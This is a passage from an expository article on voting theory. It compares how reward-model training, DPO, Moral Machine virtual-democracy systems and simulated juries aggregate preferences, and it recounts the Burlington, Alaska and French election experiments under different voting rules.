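The left side is how often *y* wins against a randomly drawn rival, which is its Borda score expressed as a share. The right side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. In the earlier example with 55 voters, D had 136 Borda points to E's 134, so D's reward is slightly higher.

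The result depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of policy B, under which the chatbot gives its own verdict, and everyone ranks the copy next to the original. D gains 29 points and E gains 33, so E takes the lead by 167 to 165, even though nobody has changed their mind about D or E. Because language models often produce such near-copies, Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer then has to define how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

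Real reward models also cannot score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under this restriction, a model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which a true Borda count would never do.

The chatbot's behaviour before preference training matters as well. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, analyse DPO as a voting rule that takes both the ballots and the starting model as inputs. In their idealised version, the trained model's probability of giving answer *x* is proportional to

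(starting probability of *x*) × (strength of *x*)^(1/β)

Each answer's strength is estimated from the comparisons in the same way a reward model is fitted, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the starting one. If everyone ranks all the answers without ties and the starting model is equally likely to give each answer, the final probabilities follow the Borda order. The order may differ if these conditions don't hold. For example, if training triples the odds of one answer relative to another, but the second was ten times as likely at the start, the chatbot will still give the second more often.

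Holliday and colleagues also found that DPO violates two conditions about adding a voter that a standard probabilistic version of the Borda count satisfies. One is that an extra voter who ranks an answer first should not make that answer less likely. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to how training ranks the answers, but less reliable for predicting how often the finished chatbot gives each one.

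*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), examines how the finished model affects each person. They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of fixed features of the answers, and that the prompts in training resemble those in use. Under these assumptions, training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each prompt and following that person's choice. This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns the order of the rewards, because a chatbot that chooses its answers with some randomness can favour those with higher rewards and still sometimes give the others.

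Wojtowicz and colleagues then estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, and calculated the effects of several training methods. Pooled training and maximising total welfare both left some people worse off than if the chatbot had chosen between the two answers at random. Another method kept each person's welfare at or above a set minimum, but average welfare fell as that minimum rose.

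## Simulated juries and the Moral Machine

A chatbot or a self-driving car makes too many decisions for people to vote on each one. Some researchers therefore use an approach called virtual democracy, in which they learn a model of each person's values from a sample of that person's choices and count the models' predictions as votes on each new decision.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built an early system of this kind using answers from the Moral Machine, the online experiment about self-driving cars. Their paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, presented at AAAI in 2018, concludes that the choice of voting rule is "moot" under fairly weak assumptions. If they are right, a developer who models people's values doesn't need to worry about which rule to use.

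### How the system decides

The system works in four steps.

1. **Collect choices.** The Moral Machine shows each visitor 13 dilemmas with two possible outcomes, such as killing three passengers or two pedestrians. The dataset has about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people.
2. **Model each person.** The researchers estimate how much weight each person gives to 23 features of an outcome, including how many people die, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are children, athletes or doctors. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features plus some random noise, since people are not perfectly consistent.
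3. **Average the models.** The researchers average all 1.3 million sets of weights into one, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. **Vote.** Because of the noise, the averaged model can rank the available outcomes in different orders, some more likely than others. The system treats these probabilities as shares of an electorate and applies a voting rule.

### Swap-dominance

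The argument that the aggregation rule doesn't matter depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. In this invented example, 100 people rank three options.

| A above B | People | A and B exchanged | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 20 |
| A, C, B | 20 | B, C, A | 12 |
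| C, A, B | 12 | C, B, A | 6 |

A swap-dominates B because the first number in each row is at least as large as the second. Suppose some rule chose B and not A, and we exchange A and B on the surplus ballots in each row (10, 8 and 6). Each exchange moves B up and A down. If gaining support never hurts an option under this rule, B still wins and A still loses. But the new profile is the original with the names A and B exchanged, so if the rule also treats all options alike, it must now choose A. This is a contradiction, so no rule with both properties can choose B without A.

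If one option swap-dominates all the others, every rule that meets these conditions and counts all voters equally will therefore choose it or place it in a tie for first. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland meet both requirements. Instant runoff does not, because extra support can sometimes make an option lose, but it still picks the same winner. The option continues to swap-dominate its remaining rivals after one is eliminated, so it has at least as many first places as any other option in every round and can be eliminated only through a tie.

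In the averaged model, the option with the highest average score always swap-dominates the rest. The noise is equally large for every option and independent between them, so if A has a higher average score than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as likely as the same ranking with A and B swapped. The car can therefore pick the option with the highest average score without holding the simulated election.

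### What the averaged model leaves out

The theorem is sound, but averaging removes the disagreement among 1.3 million people before any voting rule applies, leaving a single set of values plus noise. The rules pick the same winner from that averaged profile, but might not if applied to the actual people's preferences. In the earlier example with 55 voters, no policy swap-dominates any other, so the rules could pick five different winners.

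To check how much averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models. The two methods picked the same option in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so averaging closely approximates the Borda count on this data. The test doesn't show how often plurality or instant runoff would have chosen differently given the same individual models.

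A developer could keep more of the disagreement between people by summarising them as several clusters instead of one average. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest this as a way to improve accuracy, but acknowledge that their framework "would not apply" to such a model. Six clusters with very little noise could reproduce the 55-voter profile almost exactly, along with its five winners. With clusters, the theorem no longer guarantees that the rules will agree, though they still might if one option is popular in every cluster.

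Some evidence suggests that Moral Machine answers form clusters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, mainly studied language models but also fitted their method to human answers. They estimated that the human choices reflect about 2.6 distinct orderings, on a scale where 1 means a single shared ordering and two equally common orderings count as 2. They did not test voting rules, so it is unknown how much this clustering affects which option wins.

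### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, criticise averaging for a different reason. They consider a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and ask how often the averaged model's choice matches the minority's when the groups disagree. They treat each group's weights as a vector. If dilemmas vary evenly in all directions, the share on which the groups disagree is the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees.

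The table applies their formula to a minority of 40%.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |

The minority always wins less than its 40% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree about nearly everything. A majority vote on each dilemma would be worse for the minority, which would lose every dispute. So the criticism is a reason to look for a proportional method, but not to prefer majority voting.

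Feffer and colleagues also show that people can gain by exaggerating. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average exactly match its true preferences. In any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Exaggeration is less of a worry for the Moral Machine than for a public consultation with known stakes, because the Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to think their answers would control a car.

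Two alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority its proportional share, but few people would accept it for life-and-death decisions.

### A proportional alternative to the average

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (May 2026) propose a method that needs no lottery. They study how a group should choose a decision rule that it will use repeatedly, such as a formula for ranking patients or chatbot answers. The ordinary average is the set of weights with the smallest total squared distance from everyone's weights, while their angular mean minimises the total squared angle.

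In the two-group example, the angular mean gives the minority exactly 40% of disputes at every angle in the table. Baharav and colleagues proved that any group that has identical preferences and makes up a share α of the population agrees with the resulting rankings on at least a share α of all pairwise comparisons in the long run. The proof assumes, as Feffer and colleagues do, that the options vary evenly in all directions.

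The researchers then applied several rules to the same learned models, so each rule counts the same simulated voters. The Moral Machine voters are models of 137 countries, like those Dong and colleagues used. The first column uses all 24 features, and the second uses only the two that divided the countries most, large women and male executives. Each figure is the share of pairwise comparisons on which the rule agrees with the country it serves worst, converted from the researchers' proportionality scores.

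| Rule | All features | Two most divisive features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 81% | 0.3% |
| Angular mean | 81% | 1.4% |
| Borda count | 81% | 3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 81% | 22% |

The last rule ranks options one at a time by Borda score and reduces a voter's influence after each choice that the voter supported.

With all the features, the choice of rule hardly matters. The ordinary average and the angular mean are only 0.03 degrees apart, so they would disagree on about one comparison in 6,000. With two features, the rules differ more, but proportionality guarantees little to a country that is one of 137 voters. The angular mean meets this guarantee even though it overrules the worst-served country in almost every comparison.

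Country models leave out disagreement within each country, which could make the rules look more alike than they are. But Baharav and colleagues found similar results with models of individuals. In data from 404 people about kidney allocation and 19 people involved in food donation, individuals' opinions varied far more than countries' did, yet the two kinds of average would still disagree on fewer than 1% of comparisons. This is probably the best evidence that the method of averaging seldom matters for this sort of model.

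Another option is to keep the voters separate and share out decisions over time. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) had models of different countries vote on series of Moral Machine dilemmas under proportional rules, including proportional approval voting. If 30% of voters agree in every round, these rules give them about 30% of the decisions. When the countries disagreed, the results satisfied them more equally than a single model trained on everyone's answers did. That comparison changes both the voters and the rule, so it can't isolate the rule's effect.

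### Juries from three centuries

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) also keeps the voters separate, so swap-dominance doesn't guarantee that the rules will agree. Rachel Freedman, a researcher at Berkeley, wants AI systems to keep up with changing values without expensive retraining. In her proposed pipeline, a language model drafts several answers to a question, a jury of learned models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. New jurors join as society changes.

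Freedman tested the idea on simulated people with simulated values. Each has a weight for six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand for three periods, each with two camps:

- 16th century: 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists
- 20th century: half traditionalists and half liberals
- 21st century: 70% progressives and 30% conservatives

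Claude Opus 5 wrote ten answers to each of three questions, about equal rights for women, marriage with the husband as head of the household, and trying people for witchcraft. Separate instances of the same model rated how far each answer supports or opposes the six concerns. To score an answer, each juror's weight on a concern is multiplied by the answer's rating on that concern, and the results are added up. Jurors voted with weights that Freedman had estimated from 20 noisy choices per person, as a real system would have to.

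Each jury had 30 members, either all from one period or ten from each. Freedman drew 200 juries of each type and applied four rules to their rankings. For each rule, the table identifies by number the answer that won most often and gives the share of juries that chose it. The correlation measures how similar two jurors' rankings are on average, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed.

| Question and jury | Correlation | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland | Minimum share of juries with a split |
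|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights, 16th | 0.74 | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 0% |
| Women's rights, 20th | 0.08 | 8 (67%) | 8 (81%) | 8 (97%) | 8 (94%) | 30% |
| Women's rights, 21st | 0.50 | 3 (100%) | 3 (95%) | 3 (55%) | 3 (93%) | 45% |
| Women's rights, mixed | 0.04 | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) | 33% |
| Marriage, 16th | 0.73 | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) | 4 (95%) | 4 (95%) | 3% |
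| Marriage, 20th | 0.09 | 6 (64%) | 6 (81%) | 6 (85%) | 6 (84%) | 21% |
| Marriage, 21st | 0.49 | 9 (89%) | 9 (64%) | 1 (94%) | 9 (51%) | 83% |
| Marriage, mixed | 0.01 | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (70%) | 6 (80%) | 27% |
| Witchcraft, 16th | 0.85 | 3 (91%) | 3 (98%) | 3 (99%) | 3 (98%) | 8% |
| Witchcraft, 20th | 0.08 | 3 (57%) | 3 (71%) | 3 (79%) | 3 (57%) | 22% |
| Witchcraft, 21st | 0.40 | 9 (97%) | 9 (81%) | 4 (98%) | 4 (59%) | 95% |
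| Witchcraft, mixed | 0.06 | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (81%) | 30% |

All four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine single-period cases, but in only one of the three mixed cases. On women's rights, the mixed juries usually chose answer 6 under plurality and instant runoff, and answer 8 under Borda and Copeland. Answer 6 is to keep women out of politics, while answer 8 is that women earned the vote through their wartime work and Parliament should extend it in orderly steps. Under Freedman's typical weights, traditionalists from both earlier periods ranked answer 6 first, while 21st-century progressives ranked it tied for last and answer 8 tied for fourth.

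### Does diversity explain the splits?

Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups. The table supports this only weakly, because if the four splits had fallen at random among the 12 cases, the mixed juries would have had at least two of them about 24% of the time.

The single-period juries are also counterevidence, because the rules disagreed more when the jurors were more alike. With the 20th-century jurors, who had almost no correlation with one another (0.08 to 0.09), all the rules had the same usual winner on every question. With the 21st-century jurors, whose correlations were 0.40 to 0.50, the rules had different usual winners on two of the three questions.

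Comparing only the usual winners also understates how often the rules disagreed. In the 21st-century case on women's rights, plurality chose answer 3 in every jury, but Borda did so in only 55%, so the two rules differed in at least 45% of juries even though the case counts as agreement. The last column of the table gives this minimum for every case. The true shares may be higher, so the column can't rank the types of jury with certainty. But each 21st-century case has a higher minimum than any case with another type of jury, including mixed juries.

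The average correlation may be a poor measure of the kind of diversity that matters. Two equal camps with opposed views have an average correlation near zero, but the rules can still agree if both camps like the same compromise. This seems to have happened with the 20th-century juries on women's rights, where Answer 8 is the typical liberal's first choice and the typical traditionalist's joint second.

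The 21st-century splits probably depend more on the list of answers. On marriage, the typical progressive scores answer 9 at 4.7 and answers 1 and 2 at 4.6 each, so small differences between jurors decide which comes first. Answers 1 and 2 have identical ratings because Freedman deliberately included near-copies, which can change a Borda result. On witchcraft, progressives slightly prefer answer 9 to answer 4, while conservatives strongly prefer answer 4. Plurality reflects only the majority's slight preference, but Borda also counts the conservatives' lower rankings.

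A better test would vary the mix of jurors while keeping the answers fixed, repeat this without the near-copies, and count the splits for each jury. Freedman plans larger experiments and says the present ones are too limited to support general conclusions about when the choice of rule matters.

The split on women's rights is the only one in which changing the rule reversed the answer a user would see. On marriage, both 21st-century winners reject the husband's authority, and both mixed-jury winners accept it. On witchcraft, both 21st-century winners oppose the trials.

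## Public elections recounted in Burlington, Alaska and France

Voters in a public election have to live with the winner, whereas Freedman's simulated jurors had nothing to gain from a vote and people who rank chatbot answers for a study have very little. Researchers have used records of how each voter ranked the candidates to recount two American instant-runoff elections under other rules. In France, researchers set up a second ballot box at polling stations and asked people who had just voted for president to vote again on a different kind of ballot.

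### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff in March 2009. The Republican Kurt Wright received 2,951 first-choice votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss 2,585, the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,063, the independent Dan Smith 1,306 and the Green candidate James Simpson 35.

Simpson and Smith were eliminated first, and their ballots passed to the other three candidates. *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) uses the city's files to tally the 8,829 ballots that remained.

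| First choice | Ballots | Montroll second | Kiss second | Wright second | Nobody second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 3,294 | 1,510 | 495 | – | 1,289 |
| Kiss | 2,981 | 2,043 | – | 370 | 568 |
| Montroll | 2,554 | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 |

Plurality elects Wright, who has the most first-place votes both here and in the first round. Instant runoff removes Montroll. Kiss gains 1,332 of Montroll's ballots, Wright gains 767, and the other 455 drop out of the count. Kiss then wins by 4,313 to 4,061. A two-option runoff also elects Kiss, because he and Wright were the top two from the start. But in head-to-head votes Montroll beats Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476, Wright by 4,597 to 3,664 and Smith by 4,570 to 2,997. He also beats Simpson, so he is the Condorcet winner.

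Other researchers have found the same three winners, with counts that differ by a few votes. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, add that Montroll wins the Borda count, with or without the weaker candidates. Some voters left lines blank, which makes the Borda count ambiguous, but *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compares five ways of scoring such ballots, and Montroll wins under all of them.

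Blank lines also affect the head-to-head result. The 1,289 people who ranked only Wright gave no opinion on Montroll and Kiss, so the 4,064 who preferred Montroll to Kiss are only 46% of the 8,829 voters. For Kiss to overtake Montroll, at least 939 of the people who ranked only Wright, or 73%, would have had to prefer Kiss. Only 25% of Wright's supporters who did rank one above the other preferred Kiss, so Montroll's lead is fairly safe.

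Montroll lost because instant runoff ignores a voter's second choice until their first choice is eliminated. More than two thirds of Kiss's supporters ranked Montroll second, as did the largest group of Wright's supporters. Those 3,553 second-choice rankings could not help him while Kiss and Wright were still in the race. Bristow-Johnson calls this a "center squeeze" because it tends to hurt a candidate who stands between two others.

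A small change to the rule, called bottom-two runoff, would have prevented this. The two candidates with the fewest first-place votes face each other head-to-head, and the loser is eliminated. Montroll would have beaten Kiss and then Wright.

McCune and McCune also calculate that if 750 of Wright's voters had ranked Kiss first, the extra support would have made Kiss lose the election. Wright would then have had the fewest first-place votes, and Kiss would have faced Montroll in the last round.

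Burlington's voters repealed instant runoff in 2010. They returned to a system in which a candidate with at least 40% of the vote wins outright and otherwise the top two go to a runoff. On the 2009 ballots, that rule would also have elected Kiss.

### Alaska, 2022

In August 2022 Alaska used instant runoff for the first time, in a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) and *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) separately reconstructed the rankings from the state's records and reached identical figures.

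| First choice | Ballots | Begich second | Peltola second | Palin second | Nobody second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | – | 4,645 | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | 3,652 | – | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 15,467 | 27,053 | 11,290 |

Peltola wins under plurality with 40% of first-choice votes. She also wins under instant runoff, beating Palin by 91,266 to 86,026 in the final round after Begich is eliminated. Yet Begich beats Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451, and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), which also studies the records, likewise identifies Begich as the Condorcet winner. If unranked candidates earn nothing, he also wins the Borda count, with 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717.

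The rules therefore produce two different winners in Alaska, compared with three in Burlington. Peltola wins under plurality and instant runoff, while Begich wins under the Borda count and head-to-head majorities. Missing second choices are again unlikely to explain the split. Peltola could overtake Begich only if about 70% of the people who ranked Palin alone preferred Peltola to Begich. Among Palin voters who ranked one of the two above the other, only 10% preferred Peltola.

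Palin would have lost to either rival head-to-head, but her presence decided who won. Without Palin, Begich would have beaten Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune attribute the split to a close race with unusual politics. Most Alaskan voters seemed to want a Republican, but most did not want Palin.

The researchers agree on the counts in the two elections but draw different conclusions from them. Bristow-Johnson calls the Burlington result "a failure of democracy", because the 3,476 people who preferred Kiss to Montroll prevailed over the 4,064 who preferred Montroll. That argument takes head-to-head majorities as the standard, which supporters of other rules dispute. Graham-Squire and McCune think that two or more candidates can have a strong claim to victory in a race like Alaska's, and that the election does not discredit instant runoff. Both sides accept that such results are unusual, and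 *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) calls Alaska's set of ballots "exceptionally rare".

### A second ballot box in France

France elects its president in two rounds. Each voter names one candidate, and if nobody wins a majority, the top two meet in a runoff. In 2002, 2007 and 2012, researchers invited people who had just voted in the official first round to fill in an experimental ballot nearby, using booths, envelopes and ballot boxes like the official ones.

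| Year | Places | Participants | Share of official voters there | Experimental ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Gy-les-Nonains, Orsay | 2,597 | 78% | Approval |
| 2007 | Cigné, Louvigny, Illkirch-Graffenstaden | 2,836 | 62% | Approval, and ratings from 0 to 2 |
| 2012 | Louvigny, Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg | 2,340 | 54% | Approval, and one of three rating scales |

The participants were not representative of French voters. The experiments were held in only a few places, and some candidates' supporters were more willing to take part than others'. In 2002, for instance, few voters for the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen took part. In 2007, supporters of Nicolas Sarkozy, the main right-wing candidate, were over-represented, and those of the centrist François Bayrou were slightly under-represented. The researchers corrected for these biases before comparing their results with the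 official ones.

*Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010) gives corrected national estimates for the first two experiments. In the official first round of 2002, Le Pen came second with 16.9%, narrowly ahead of Lionel Jospin, the main candidate of the left, and so reached the runoff. Under approval voting, the estimates put Jospin second, approved by 32.9% of voters, and Le Pen fourth. Bayrou rose from fourth to third, and the Green candidate Noël Mamère from seventh to fifth. Jacques Chirac came first under both rules and went on to win the presidency.

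### Bayrou's lead in 2007

In 2007 different candidates led on the two ballots. The table shows, in percentages, the official national vote, the approval estimate for the whole country and the uncorrected approval rates in each place.

| | Official first round | Approval, France | Cigné | Louvigny | Illkirch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Sarkozy | **31.2** | 35.9 | 37.2 | 37.9 | **51.1** |
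| Ségolène Royal | 25.9 | 41.6 | **49.8** | **51.3** | 37.7 |
| François Bayrou | 18.8 | **42.8** | 40.5 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen | 10.4 | 13.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 15.2 |

Bayrou came third in the official vote and missed the runoff, which Sarkozy won against Royal, the main candidate of the left. Bayrou came first under approval voting. Le Pen fell from fourth to seventh, while Olivier Besancenot, of the far left, rose from fifth to fourth, with 27.9% approval compared with 4.1% of the official vote. Baujard and Igersheim report that the same people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 2 confirmed the general pattern.

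Bayrou came second in all three places, closely in Louvigny and Illkirch and more distantly in Cigné, but his rivals' support varied much more from place to place. Across all the ballots, 1,340 people approved Bayrou, 1,216 Sarkozy and 1,176 Royal.

The national estimate depends on a model of how people choose one candidate from those they approve. Each candidate *c* has a number λ, which the researchers call a lever. A voter who approves a set of candidates *B* picks *c* from that set with probability

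P(vote for *c*) = λ(*c*) / sum of λ(*d*) over every *d* in *B*

A high lever means that a candidate easily turns approvals into official votes. The researchers can estimate the levers where they have both approval and official ballots, then use them to estimate approvals from official results elsewhere.

For 2007, Sarkozy's lever is 1 and Bayrou's is 0.00465, so the model gives anyone who approved only those two a 99.5% chance of voting for Sarkozy. That seems implausibly high. Bayrou's corrected lead over Royal is only 1.2 points, which is too small to rely on with a model this crude. Sarkozy's fall from first place is better supported, because he trailed Bayrou on the uncorrected ballots even though his supporters were over-represented.

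The counting rule still affects the result after people have given their approvals. When Blair and colleagues tested group-aware consensus on this same election, Bayrou came 11th.

### Three rating scales in 2012

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) describes the third experiment. Everyone filled in an approval ballot and also graded the ten candidates, and the candidate with the highest total grade won. The grades ran from −1 to 1 in Louvigny, from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg, as in French schools.

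This time the researchers used a simpler correction. They kept only the 1,294 people who revealed their official vote, and weighted them so that those votes matched the national result. François Hollande, the main candidate of the left, had received votes from 41.1% of this group but 28.6% of voters nationally, so each of his supporters was given a weight of about 0.7. This corrects each candidate's share of supporters, but it assumes that the Hollande voters who took part in Strasbourg graded the candidates the same way as Hollande voters elsewhere.

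The table gives the corrected ranks of the six leading candidates.

| | Official | Approval | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| François Bayrou | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva Joly | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Hollande, who won the presidency, is first in every column. Behind him, Bayrou moves up and Marine Le Pen moves down under every experimental ballot. Some of these ranks depend on tiny gaps. Bayrou had 39.20% approval and Mélenchon 39.07%, and their averages on the 20-point scale match to two decimal places.

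Approval voting changed the candidates' scores more than their ranks. Sarkozy was 1.5 points behind Hollande in the official first round but nine points behind on approval. Bayrou was 18 points behind Sarkozy officially but only about one point behind on approval. This may be why the researchers describe the same experiment differently. In their English article, they say the approval ranking differs "only slightly" from the official one, while in the summary of a French article, *Vote par approbation, vote par note*, they say it differs markedly and that ratings tend to widen the gap.

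Baujard and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the leading candidates into two types. "Exclusive" candidates, such as Sarkozy and Le Pen, have devoted supporters but little appeal to anyone else. Among people who did not officially vote for them, 19% approved Sarkozy and 12% approved Le Pen. "Inclusive" candidates draw support from other camps. The equivalent figures were 33% for Bayrou, 31% for Mélenchon and 30% for Hollande. Hollande also had a large first-round vote, which helps to explain why he won under every rule.

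Changing the rating scale did change the order, most clearly for Le Pen, who came fifth on the scale from 0 to 2 and eighth on the scale from −1 to 1. In theory the two scales are equivalent, because adding 1 to every grade on the second turns it into the first without affecting anyone's rank. After that adjustment, Le Pen's average on the second scale was 0.65, almost the same as her 0.68 on the first. She fell because less popular candidates overtook her. Joly's average rose from 0.46 to 0.83, and that of Philippe Poutou, a minor far-left candidate, rose from 0.33 to 0.71.

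The likely reason is that a blank line counted as 0 in both places, but 0 was the middle grade in Louvigny and the lowest in Saint-Étienne. A voter with no opinion of Poutou could leave him blank in Louvigny without rating him as badly as a candidate they disliked, while in Saint-Étienne a blank put him level with the candidates they rejected. In 2007, Baujard and Igersheim had avoided a negative grade because it might allow a candidate hardly anyone knew to win.

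However, each scale was used in only one place, so local differences could explain part of the change. Weighting by official vote removes some of these differences, but randomly assigning the scales within one town would be a stricter test.

Later experiments moved mainly online. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) uses data from the *Voter Autrement* ("voting differently") surveys, which collected 20,076 usable approval ballots in 2017 and 1,379 in 2022. The paper weights the ballots to match official results and uses them to arrange the candidates along a political axis, so it provides no evidence on whether approval voting would have changed the winner.

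### What changed in each comparison

In the Burlington and Alaska recounts, only the counting rule changed. In the French experiments, the same people voted on the same day but used a new ballot. The stakes also differed, because the experimental votes could not elect anyone.

Baujard and colleagues give two reasons for the French results. First, approval and rating ballots let people support several candidates. Second, some people voting on the official ballot abandon a favourite who seems unlikely to win, which they have no reason to do on an experimental ballot. The French figures can't show how much each effect contributed.

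### Would people have voted differently?

The main objection to recounting ballots under another rule is that people adapt their votes to the rule in force. This objection applies to Burlington, where Wright won the plurality recount but nobody was voting under plurality.

The French ballots offer some direct evidence that people adapt, because each person's official vote can be compared with the grades they gave. On the 20-point scale, 78.1% of voters had chosen the one candidate they graded highest, and 13.1% had chosen one of several tied for the top grade. The other 8.8% had voted for someone they graded below another candidate, which Baujard and colleagues take as clear evidence of strategic voting. The true share could be as high as 22%, depending on how many of the voters with tied top grades also voted strategically.

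Half of the clearly strategic votes, about 4.4% of all votes, went to Hollande. That is three times his official first-round lead over Sarkozy. If everyone had voted for their favourite, Sarkozy might well have come first in that round, although both men would probably still have reached the runoff. The estimate comes from a small number of ballots in one city and assumes that the grades were sincere. Participants often used the middle grades, which suggests they were sincere, since a tactical voter would give only the highest and lowest.

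When a rule uses a different ballot, researchers also have to guess how people would fill it in. Clelland used the Alaskan rankings to estimate the result under approval voting, assuming that everyone approves their first choice and nobody approves their last. Any of the three candidates could win, depending on how many people also approve their second choice. Begich could receive from 53,810 to 135,266 approvals, Peltola from 75,799 to 94,918 and Palin from 58,973 to 90,671.

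If supporters of every candidate were equally willing to approve a second choice, Begich would overtake Peltola once about 35% of the voters who ranked a second choice also approved that candidate. Clelland thinks this is unlikely and expects that Peltola would still have won. The threshold in the paper is 1.36 approvals per ballot, while three-candidate races under approval voting in St. Louis averaged only 1.1 or 1.2. But the 1.36 figure leaves out the 30% of Alaskan voters who ranked just one candidate. Averaged over all ballots, the threshold is about 1.25, so the contest would have been closer than Clelland suggests.

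Clelland is much more confident about STAR voting, in which people score candidates from 0 to 5 and the top two scorers then meet in a head-to-head vote. If every voter gave their first choice five stars and their second choice only one, Begich would reach the final with Peltola and beat her.

Burlington's ballots show how much tactical voting was needed to change each result. The table lists groups of voters who could have obtained a winner they liked better by voting tactically. Bristow-Johnson calculated the figure for instant runoff, *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* gives the one for the Borda count, and the other two follow from the table of Burlington ballots above.

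| Rule | Winner on the actual ballots | Tactic | Voters needed | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, three candidates | Wright | Montroll supporters who prefer Kiss to Wright vote for Kiss | 314 of 1,332 | Kiss |
| Instant runoff | Kiss | Wright supporters who rank Montroll second put him first | 371 of 1,510 | Montroll |
| Condorcet winner, with instant runoff if there is none | Montroll | Kiss supporters who rank Montroll second move him below Wright | 467 of 2,043 | Kiss |
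| Borda count (one version) | Montroll | Kiss supporters who rank Montroll second list only Kiss | 692 of 1,328 | Kiss |

In every row, fewer than one voter in twelve could have changed the winner. That is no more than the share of French voters who clearly voted tactically in the Strasbourg data, so the objection is serious. But the tactics require between 23% and 52% of a particular group to see that their honest ballot will fail and to know which change would help. Some tactics can also backfire. If Kiss's supporters moved Montroll below Wright under a Condorcet rule with a different fallback, they could elect Wright, whom they liked least.

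Candidates also adapt to the voting rule. In *Instant Runoff Voting*, Gierzynski, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, argues that ordinary single-seat elections push like-minded parties to unite behind one candidate, and that instant runoff lets them avoid doing so. Kiss and Montroll might not both have run in a plurality election. Gierzynski also criticises instant runoff for rejecting Montroll, but cautions that it is "difficult to know how any race would play out under different rules". Baujard and colleagues likewise decline to predict how the French election would have turned out under another system, since the parties and their platforms might have differed.

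Because of these responses, the Burlington ballots cannot show that Wright would have become mayor under plurality, or that Montroll would have under a Condorcet rule. This problem is much smaller when organisers choose a rule after the ballots are in, because people who voted without knowing the rule could not adapt to it.

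## How often rules disagree, and what predicts it

Burlington and Alaska became well known because different voting rules would have picked different winners there, so they are a poor guide to how often rules disagree. The table lists them with the other cases.

| Case | Same votes under each rule? | What the group chose | Rules compared | Did the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
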